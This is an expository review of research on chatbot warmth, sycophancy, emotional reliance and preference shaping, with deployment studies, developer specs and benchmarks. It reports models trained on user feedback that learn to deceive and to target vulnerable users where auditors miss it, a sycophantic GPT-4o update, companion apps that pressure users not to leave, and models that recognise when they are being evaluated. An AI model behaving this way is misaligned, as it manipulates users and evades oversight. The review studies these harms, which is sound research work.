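To find a direction for warmth, the researchers had other models write replies to 1,000 prompts at five levels, from very cold to very warm, with the same facts and recommendations at every level. An automated review found that no reply in the 503 sets meant to contradict the user endorsed the user's false belief. The researchers used only the coldest and warmest replies, and took sycophancy examples from an existing dataset.

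Adding the warmth direction and subtracting the sycophancy direction is the obvious approach, but it works badly if they overlap. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that their cosine similarity is 0.5. Moving one unit towards warmth and one unit away from sycophancy then changes the model's position along the warmth direction by only

1 − 0.5 = 0.5,

so half of the added warmth is lost. The researchers' method replaces these pushes with a change of coordinates:

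1. Split the model's activation into an amount of warmth, an amount of sycophancy and a remainder that involves neither direction. In symbols, x = r + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂, where x is the activation, r the remainder, u₁ and u₂ the two directions, and c₁ and c₂ the amounts.
2. Rescale the amounts so that, for each trait, +1 matches typical examples that have it and −1 matches typical examples of its opposite.
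3. Set warmth to +1 and sycophancy to −1, whatever they were before.
4. Put the parts back together, with the remainder unchanged, and let the model continue.

They tested the steered model on questions with two possible answers. The figures below show how often it favoured the sycophantic answer or the warm one, as a percentage:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
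| More warmth only | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, simple addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, new method | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Steering the model only to reduce sycophancy lowered its warmth by 35 points. The new method recovered 16.5 of those points, compared with 3.5 for simple addition, but still left the model 18.5 points less warm than before steering.

The second row looks more encouraging because sycophancy did not rise with warmth, but it is a weak test of whether a large increase in warmth would be safe. Warmth rose by only 4.5 points, and sycophancy was already very high.

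Ogasawara and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is incomplete. When they plotted activations along the two directions, few examples fell in the warm, non-sycophantic region, even after the change of coordinates. They suspect that some examples contain elements of both traits despite their efforts to avoid this. The model may also have learned to associate kind wording with agreement, so that it represents a kind correction as sycophantic. The warmth direction may also partly represent length, since the warmest reply was longer than the coldest in about 80% of the sets.

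A direction that researchers label as empathy may also represent something else. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) defined empathy as willingness to leave a task to meet someone's need, and found a direction for it in three small models. In one of them, Phi-3, both empathic and other text scored below zero, but empathic text scored closer to zero. Cadile suggests that the direction may measure a lack of focus on the task rather than the presence of empathy. The test set had only 15 pairs of examples, so this is weak evidence, but strengthening such a direction might make a model focus less on the user's request.

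### Comfort in place of an answer

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied this failure in ordinary advice and called it goal displacement. In their example, someone who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A useful reply acknowledges the fear, then tells them to file for unemployment benefits today and check their health insurance. A reply that shows goal displacement tells them to take their time and assures them they aren't alone, but omits the practical steps.

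Raters tell the two apart by mentally deleting every sentence that only offers support and judging whether the rest is a complete answer. A warm reply passes if it also contains the help. Ariel and Laban used this test to score 4,134 replies from 18 models to 230 scenarios. Some scenarios contained a hard limit, such as a missed deadline that made the user's plan impossible. In others, the user was distressed and wanted only comfort, so raters looked for the opposite mistake, unrequested advice.

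| Models | Hard limit, no distress: comfort replaced help | Hard limit and distress: comfort replaced help | Distress only: advice replaced comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 4.4% | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| Mid-tier | 13.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Large open models | 6.2% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| Small open models | 13.8% | 33.3% | 31.7% |

GPT-4o accounts for all of the first figure in the frontier row and about half of the second. The other six frontier models let comfort replace help in under 1% of the scenarios with a hard limit. This problem is evidently avoidable, and its decline shows that developers can keep replies useful without removing the kindness.

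Displacement is also different from sycophancy. Of 80 replies to complicated problems where the user put little social pressure on the model, raters judged 28 sycophantic and 6 displaced, and 3 were both. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 2 replies to be both (28 × 6 / 80 = 2.1). Six displaced replies are too few to rule out a moderate link, but many replies flattered the user and still gave proper help.

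A reply that offers comfort instead of an answer doesn't necessarily change what the user wants. The person who lost their job may notice that the chatbot didn't answer and ask again. Or they may feel so much better that they put off filing for benefits, in which case the comfort has changed what they want to do that day. Ariel and Laban scored only the first reply, so their results don't show which of these happened.

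The opposite mistake may matter more for steering. Suppose Dana says that she just needs to vent, and the chatbot gives her a list of steps for moving out. The raters would count this as a failure to comfort her. But the chatbot has also treated moving out as the next thing to plan, though she hasn't said she wants to. Recognising that she wanted to be heard would probably both make her feel more understood and influence her desires less.

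### Training on users' approval

The examples of warmth so far came from text that researchers had prepared. A developer can also train a model on feedback from its users. Users rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and training makes the kinds of reply they approved of more common. This rewards good answers, but also anything else that earns a thumbs up, including flattery, comforting falsehoods and changing what the user hopes to hear.

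Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

The incentive is easy to see with invented approval rates:

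| Reply | Most users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest to everyone | 70% | 50% | 69.6% |
| Manipulative to everyone | 40% | 95% | 41.1% |
| Manipulative only to vulnerable users | 70% | 95% | 70.5% |

Manipulating everyone is a bad strategy, and a developer would notice it quickly. Manipulating only the vulnerable users gains 0.9 points over honesty, and training can reinforce even a small gain if it is consistent. This selective manipulation is also hard to detect, because an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Another model could screen the replies during training, but it would remove only the manipulation it detected, and subtler kinds might still earn the reward.

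These users were simulated, and the researchers made some of them vulnerable, so the experiment doesn't show how common such targeting is in products. OpenAI later withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update, which showed that a popular chatbot can become too agreeable. Manipulation in the simulations didn't require anyone to intend it, which is consistent with the earlier formal models.

Research since then has complicated the idea that approval is the main culprit. Ibrahim and colleagues made models more sycophantic without using any approval signal, just by having them imitate warm text. Training on preferences can also help. Ariel and Laban compared versions of OLMo-2, an open model, from successive stages of its training. When users were distressed and faced a hard limit, comfort replaced help in 52.3% of replies both before and after the model learned to imitate example answers. After training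 on comparisons between better and worse replies, the rate fell to 13.8%. (Two AI judges supplied these scores, and AI judges agreed only moderately with outside human raters on displacement.)

The effect of such training presumably depends on what the people or programs comparing replies reward. A judge who checks whether the reply solved the problem will favour substance, but a user who rates a soothing reply a second after reading it may not. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They don't yet know whether either approach would preserve both qualities. Accuracy is easier to score than warmth when the user asks about medicine or geography. But if a user asks whether she should stay with her partner, the developer has no correct answer to check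 the reply against, and would need some other way to reward it for leaving the decision to her.

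## Records of deployed chatbots and companion apps

People regularly ask chatbots whether to stay with their partners, and the companies that run the chatbots keep records of those conversations. The records cover far more people than any trial, and those people chose their own topics and talked without being paid. But nobody randomly assigned them to a warm or a plain chatbot, so the records provide no baseline for judging whether a chatbot changed what anyone wanted.

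### Distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They searched for conversations that could have each of these effects:

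1. Reality distortion: Claude confirms a doubtful belief or supplies false information. In a severe case, it might agree with a user that the government is plotting against him.
2. Value judgement distortion: the user lets Claude decide what is right, who is to blame or what matters.
3. Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on values, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote.

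To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read this sample for them. One model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as requests for help with code, and a stronger one rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe". A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the ratings describe the potential for distortion, whether or not any occurred. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

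| Potential for distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are a tiny share of conversations, but at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

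About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. In one group of severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and some users ended relationships on that basis.

These users had nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?" Anthropic concludes that they gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with it rather than pushing them in a direction. That may be true of each conversation, but the researchers examined conversations one at a time, so they couldn't see whether users had got into the habit of asking for verdicts during earlier conversations, when Claude supplied them readily.

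The rates are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. They compared the classifier's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time, but 50 conversations are too few to test ratings this rare. If, hypothetically, the classifier wrongly gave a severe rating for reality distortion to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, these mistakes would account for 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases in the sample, and a check of 50 conversations would almost certainly miss the problem. The process also missed some real cases, because the first model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe.

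### What a transcript can show about a preference

None of the three categories measures whether a person's preferences changed. If a man decided last month to end his relationship and now asks Claude to write the message, his conversation counts toward action distortion, although Claude hasn't changed what he wants. Dana's conversation might barely count toward any category, because she never asked her chatbot to judge Tom or tell her what to do.

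A different classifier could look for the change directly. If Dana writes at nine that she doesn't want to leave Tom and at ten that she does, a language model could easily detect that the two statements differ. But it couldn't determine whether an hour with her diary would have had the same effect, whether she had wanted to leave all along and was only now admitting it, or whether she still wanted to leave the next morning.

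Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They found none for value judgements, the category closest to a changed want. This is weak evidence that no such distortions happened, because they found no real example to test the classifier on. A person whose values have shifted may also feel no regret.

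The study has more evidence about preference for the AI itself, because people often state it openly. Claude rated about 1 conversation in 1,200 as showing severe attachment, with users declaring love or saying that they couldn't live without the AI. Most of the attached users treated the AI as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. However, its example of moderate attachment is a user who says "you understand me better than anyone", so the classifier treats a statement of feeling understood as a sign of attachment. That is sensible for finding attached users, but the figures therefore can't show how often people feel understood without becoming attached.

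### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion and across topics. This suggests that the distortion rarely put users off, but it doesn't show that they liked it, because nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message.

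Ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that users had acted or judged against their own values. This drop, which Anthropic describes as a reversal, is partly a product of the method, because those signs often included expressions of regret, and people who regret taking advice naturally rate it lower. The result for beliefs is more informative. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings, so a developer who relied on ratings would count those conversations as successes.

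Whether this matters for training depends on how developers use the ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Anthropic had built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude answer each up to 32 times, and selected the answer that the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers chosen without the preference model. So this model didn't much favour replies that took over people's decisions, but it didn't penalise them either.

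In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. But signs of vulnerability in users also rose, and people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. As the models improved, users may also have sent less feedback about basic errors, making personal conversations a larger share of those rated. The researchers found that a change in topics couldn't explain the whole increase, but they couldn't determine which of the other explanations was right.

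### Emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar analysis, done for OpenAI with researchers from MIT. They ran 25 automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as seeking support, expressing affection or using pet names. They focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random group with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day.

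Emotional use of ChatGPT was very uneven, even among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. Most of them rarely or never triggered a given classifier for emotional signs. The classifiers found such signs regularly in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people. A company that checks the average conversation could therefore miss a strong effect on a small group. Over three months, emotional use stayed level or fell for most power users and rose for a minority. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives had caused the rise.

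In their data on ordinary use, most of the classifiers detected emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. This is probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose to talk aloud. The 28-day trial, which assigned voice or text at random, produced no clear evidence that a human-sounding voice draws people into emotional conversation. A reader could therefore overestimate the effect of voice from the usage data alone.

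The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. Power users were slightly more likely to consider it one and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Users who called it a friend also had more emotional conversations with it, which suggests the classifiers detect something real. People chose whether to answer the survey, so it can't show how common these feelings are.

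The Claude study, which provides later figures, rated about 1 conversation in 2,500 as showing severe dependence, meaning that the user could hardly get through the day without the AI. Most users with moderate or severe dependence had some human support but found it inadequate, and about a quarter seemed to have none left. Some described therapy or family as useless. A single conversation can't show whether relying on an AI led them to dismiss other people or whether they turned to an AI because other people had let them down. The rates can't be compared with those for ChatGPT because the two teams defined reliance differently and studied different users.

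A newer analysis has the same problem. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study Claude conversations from April and May 2026 without reading them. Early results from a group at the University of Oxford show that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. Claude's warmth may have cheered them up, but Claude may also reply more warmly to users who are already cheerful. Anthropic adds that small differences in how a researcher words a question for the classifier can lead it to sort conversations into misleading categories, and that these mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

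### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a continuing relationship with an AI friend, partner or character. Most of them earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. In records from three chatbots, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, and the share could exceed half among the longest conversations.

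The researchers tested six apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". It exchanged four messages with the companion, then the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply used emotional pressure to prolong the conversation.

| App | Replies with emotional pressure |
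|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were to claim that leaving would hurt the companion, to demand an answer, to hint at something the user would miss, and to describe physically holding the user back. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship.

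Flourish is a well-being app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. Unlike the other five apps, it sold no premium extras. It shows that an app can offer emotional support without pressing people to stay when they try to leave. None of its replies did this in 200 attempts, so the true rate is probably below 2%. But De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure how understood each app made people feel, so the comparison doesn't show whether Flourish was worse at that.

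The business model doesn't explain everything, since Chai carries advertisements and had the lowest rate of the other five apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers also picked popular characters at random. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will object to a goodbye because that is his role, and some users presumably choose him for it. The company still profits from the objection, and if manipulation is defined by its function, it would matter whether the company promotes such characters because they keep people talking.

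### Staying without wanting to stay

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then told them to say goodbye. The companion answered at random with either an ordinary farewell or one of five replies modelled on those the apps use. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a one-line goodbye and one of the same replies, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

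| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than an ordinary farewell did. The relative increases are large because almost nobody stays after a normal goodbye, and the largest average gain was under 90 seconds. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and people who actually need to leave may be harder to delay.

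When the companion hinted that it had more to say, curiosity explained much of the effect. Expecting to enjoy the conversation did not explain why people stayed. With the other replies, anger led people to write more messages but not to stay longer, probably because they were telling the companion off. Guilt had no detectable effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

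This matters for inferring preferences from usage logs, which would show a longer session for all these people even though most of them were asking to go. The emotional pressure briefly changed what they did without making them want the companion more, and in three of the five cases the same message made readers more inclined to abandon the app. The hint at "one more thing" held people longest without making readers more inclined to leave an app that used it, though they rated it more manipulative than an ordinary farewell. A company that tracked only session lengths and cancellations would probably keep using it.

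In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, which suggests that its effect didn't depend on people feeling understood. The ordinary farewell in the 15-minute experiment was also quite warm. People were wished "a calm and peaceful day" and left within seconds, so a companion can show goodwill at parting without holding anyone back. The experiments didn't include people who had confided in a companion for a year, who might find "I need you" much harder to ignore.

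### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which is a general assistant rather than a companion app. The updated model pleased users in ways OpenAI hadn't intended, and the company began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

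OpenAI first explained the sycophantic update in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, so the model drifted towards supportive but insincere replies. For example, a user might rate a reply that encourages them to send an angry message before they learn whether sending it was a good idea.

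Williams and Carroll had found the same weakness with simulated users, and here it appeared in a product that, according to OpenAI, 500 million people used each week. OpenAI described the model's behaviour but not what happened to the users. A model that urges impulsive actions may well change what some people want to do, but we can't tell from OpenAI's account how many acted on the advice or would have acted anyway. The update could have been a rough natural experiment, because users didn't choose its date. OpenAI could have compared what people said they wanted just before April 25 with what they said in the following days.

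### Protests when GPT-4o was withdrawn

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5, as the default in ChatGPT. Many users objected, and the company temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In early 2026, it announced that it would end software developers' access to the model in February. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users who protested under the hashtag #keep4o described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors "cold" and "soulless".

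One reading of the protests is that GPT-4o had created the attachment that people then defended, which would make the protests themselves a warning sign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who argued that a model skilled at emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over the loss of a "friend of my heart". The trial by Kirk and colleagues makes this reading more plausible, because people with friendlier versions were sadder to part from them, though it used a different model.

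The other reading is that OpenAI took away something people had good reason to value. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%). Other users had spent months learning how to get good work out of GPT-4o, and complained that its sudden removal had damaged their businesses or that GPT-5 was less creative. Many also objected to having no say in the decision. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and found that users wrote about OpenAI's response and whether they could trust the company roughly as often as about their experiences with the model.

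Attachment therefore does not explain the whole movement. It may still explain the 27%, and the true proportion could be higher, since people may be embarrassed to admit in public that they miss a chatbot. These posts also do not show how common either feeling was among all users, because contented or indifferent people had no reason to write.

People grieve for good things as well as for bad habits, so their grief is consistent with either reading. A woman who slept better because she could talk to GPT-4o at night had become attached to it and had also lost something of value. The April episode doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI had already withdrawn the most sycophantic version, and Willison (2025) notes that the GPT-4o in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates by then. The users who protested in August were defending a model that had kept changing while they used it, so they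 may have missed its general manner, or just its familiarity, more than any particular set of replies.

A staggered withdrawal could have provided better evidence. Suppose OpenAI had asked for volunteers and moved a random half of them to the new model three months before the others. If, after those three months, the first group no longer missed GPT-4o and was sleeping, working and seeing friends as much as the second, their wish to keep it would look like a habit that continued use had sustained. If they still missed it and were doing worse, the loss would look real. The first result would still leave some doubt, since they might have stopped wanting GPT-4o only because they couldn't have it.

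## Developers' tests and legal rules against steering users

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update after deciding that the model wasn't behaving as intended. To make such decisions consistently, a developer needs a statement of how its model should behave and a way to test whether it does. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such statements, which cover manipulation and emotional reliance.

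OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of rules, many with sample conversations. Each rule has a level of authority, and neither users nor the companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can override rules at the highest level, "root". The October 2025 edition contains the main rules on relationships and steering. Two months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced extra principles for users aged 13 to 17.

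Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because judgement can adapt to new situations, though it accepts that relying on judgement makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate.

### What the two companies forbid

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The table lists this alongside the companies' other main provisions.

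| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | The model must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own | Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason, and should be wary of any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing |
| Engagement | Replies should benefit users, not maximise revenue or time that does them no good | Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is |
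| Emotional reliance | The model must not escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection |
| Other people | The model must not undermine a user's ability or desire to have human relationships | Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person's other sources of support |

OpenAI's test for manipulation is whether the model has an agenda of its own. OpenAI lists selective emphasis as a form of steering, but only when it serves such an agenda. The rule plausibly applies if Dana's chatbot dwells on Tom's jokes because its developer rewarded long sessions. It may not apply if the cause is an accidental bias in the training text, since nobody then has an agenda, although the effect on Dana is the same.

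Anthropic's disclosure test has a different weakness, which is that a model can be uncomfortable about disclosing an influence only if it recognises the influence. A chatbot that had become one-sided by imitating warm text might explain its reply to Dana openly but leave out the real cause because it had no access to it.

The reflective endorsement test avoids this problem because it concerns the user's own view of her reliance. But during the conversation, Claude usually has to guess what she would endorse later, and people can come to endorse a habit because they have it.

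Of OpenAI's rules, the one on human relationships comes closest to forbidding preference shaping. It protects a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions" and concerns the effect on the user, regardless of the model's aim. It is a root rule, so a companion app built on OpenAI's models can't turn it off.

But the rule isn't neutral. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends because they never feel understood by them. In the approved reply, the chatbot sympathises, warns that this might leave the user lonelier, and suggests telling the friends how they feel. So the chatbot is allowed to strengthen someone's wish for human company but not to weaken it. That is a reasonable default for most people, though perhaps not for someone whose friends treat them badly.

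In another example, close to Dana's situation, a user who isn't sure she still likes her boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI rejects a reply that tells her to leave. The approved reply tells her that only she can decide, then invites her to think back to when things started to change and what felt different. This reply leaves the decision to her but directs her attention to what went wrong. In the studies of motivational interviewing, questions about one side of a decision mostly drew out talk on that side. A more even reply would also ask what she still values about him.

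OpenAI wants its models to make users feel understood and to avoid steering them. In conversations about mental health, the model should help users "feel heard" without pretending to know what they are going through. It should affirm a person's emotional experience without affirming an unfounded belief. For instance, if a user is distressed because he thinks newscasters are reading his mind, the model should acknowledge the stress, mention that stress can cause such experiences, and suggest talking to a clinician or someone he trusts. Separating the feeling from the belief is useful when the belief is clearly false, but it helps less with Dana, because calling the jokes humiliating both acknowledges her feeling and judges what Tom did.

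OpenAI accepts some preference shaping if the user requests it. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change his mind, the model should try. Political persuasion tailored to the user is an exception. If a 41-year-old father asks the model to argue him out of his choice of candidate, it should give him general arguments and relevant information, but not arguments tailored to his circumstances. OpenAI's reason is that anyone could otherwise pose as the person they wanted to manipulate.

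App developers can also change some defaults without the user's knowledge. In one example, the model follows a developer's instruction to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction, and that some kinds of intentional deception would still break its usage policies. On this point, OpenAI's rules protect users less than they would if they defined manipulation as hidden influence.

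OpenAI writes that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's replies might not always live up to the constitution.

### Tests of what the chatbot writes

OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance when it updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025. A language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The company reported that about 50% of the August model's replies complied, compared with 97% for the updated model. These figures come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they don't measure how often replies broke the policies in ordinary emotional conversations.

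The rule on relationships concerns the user's desires, but the test checks the chatbot's text, so a model could get a perfect score and still make people more inclined to confide in it. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, validation of users' feelings was the strongest predictor of choosing a chatbot as a confidant. OpenAI's policies encourage this kind of validation, so a grading model that applies them correctly won't mark it as a failure.

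Testing single replies can also underestimate how often a long conversation goes wrong. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of encouraging dependence, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such reply in a conversation with 50 replies is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

If failures were independent, a model that passes 99% of single-reply tests would fail at least once in about four out of ten long conversations. The true figure could be lower because failures probably cluster. A chatbot that has called itself someone's only friend is likely to keep acting that way.

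Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced longer tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. These tests can reveal a chatbot that starts well but gradually becomes possessive. But a simulated user has no real friendships that could suffer, and it acts dependent only if its designers made it do so. The tests therefore measure the chatbot's behaviour under more realistic conditions, rather than its effect on people.

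A model might also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should consider evidence that the model can recognise when it is being evaluated. The same caution would apply to a test of emotional reliance if the model could easily recognise that the user was simulated.

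OpenAI has a separate set of tests for the Model Spec as a whole, which uses a small number of scenarios to cover as many of its rules as possible. OpenAI reports these overall rates of compliance:

| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Models from GPT-5 onwards do better than earlier ones, though GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly lower than GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI believes most of the improvement is real and a small part comes from judging old models by newer rules. An overall rate is a poor measure of steering, because a model could follow almost every rule on formatting and copyright and still do badly on relationships.

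### Public benchmarks

Outside researchers have built similar tests. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts, covering 31 behaviours, based on psychological theories and the experiences of people who use AI companions. Each reply is classed as companionship-reinforcing, boundary-maintaining or neutral. Companionship-reinforcing behaviour was much more common than boundary-maintaining behaviour in all four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4). The models kept different boundaries, which worried the researchers because users need both boundaries and emotional support.

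The researchers label a reply "companionship-reinforcing" based on the effect they expect it to have. They didn't check whether people who received such replies wanted more companionship from the AI. Their expectation seems reasonable for a chatbot that claims to miss the user. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became less attached to the friendliest version than to a moderately friendly one, so a model with a worse benchmark score could produce less attachment in practice.

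The grading also needs care because the original INTIMA study used one AI judge, which graded each reply once. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the benchmark to conversations in which simulated people disclose personal matters, and used three AI judges. Each judge rated ten behaviours as low, medium or high, and the three judges each gave a different rating in only about 1.57% of cases.

That doesn't establish that the judges were accurate, or even that they agreed for good reasons. Imagine three judges who ignore the replies and pick "low" 90% of the time, "medium" 8% and "high" 2%. They would all differ in only

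6 × 0.90 × 0.08 × 0.02 ≈ 0.9%

of cases. To rule this out, one would need to know how often the judges agreed on the rarer ratings, and whether people agreed with them.

HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether assistants support people's control over their own lives. Language models generate the simulated users' requests and grade the replies. Its six categories include avoiding attempts to manipulate users' values, leaving important decisions to users, and maintaining social boundaries. The 20 assistants tested gave low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation.

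Anthropic's mixed result may partly reflect a disagreement about what a good assistant does. A model that questions a user's values could be steering him or giving an honest opinion he would appreciate. The benchmark penalises such questioning, while the constitution also encourages Claude to share its real assessments. We can't tell from the score or the constitution whether users' values changed.

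### A test that includes people

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* builds on tests that Google first reported for Gemini 3 Pro. It measures both a model's *propensity* to use manipulative behaviour and its *efficacy* in changing participants' beliefs and behaviour. The researchers ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and gave some decisions real stakes.

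The researchers could therefore examine whether particular manipulative cues in the text were correlated with changes in the people who read them. A developer who scores only text has to assume this correlation. The earlier experiment with hidden objectives gives some reason to doubt it, because AI agents influenced people nearly as much without established psychological strategies as with them.

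Of these evaluations, this one comes closest to measuring steering, but it covers only part of the problem. Beliefs and behaviour can change without a change in what someone wants, and financial decisions are weak evidence of whether a lonely person will keep calling her sister. OpenAI's 28-day trial came closer to measuring that, since it recorded whom people would choose to confide in. A developer could combine the two approaches by randomly giving volunteers the old or the new version of a model for a month before release, and recording their preferences at the start and end. That would be slower and more expensive than having another model grade replies, which is presumably one reason developers rely so heavily on grading.

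### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish that:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
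2. These have the objective or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

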